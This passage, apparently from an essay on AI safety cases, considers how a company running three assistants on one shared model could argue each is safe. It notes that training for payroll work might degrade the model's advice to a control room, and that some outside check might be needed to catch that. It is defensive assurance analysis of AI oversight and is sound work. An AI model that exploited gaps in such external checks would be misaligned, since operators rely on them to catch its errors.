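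*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what the company needs. It recommends dividing a deployment into subsystems, assessing the risk from each, and then assessing how they could cause harm together. The company could treat its three assistants as subsystems. But if all three run on the same weights, the company could no longer rely on its evidence about one assistant once training for another changed the model. It would also have to account for the errors the assistants share when assessing how they could cause harm together.

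There appears to be no published safety case that assigns different assurance levels to different functions of one general-purpose model. To write one, the company would have to support the claim that training the model for payroll cannot degrade its advice to the control room, or show that something outside the model would catch the degraded advice.
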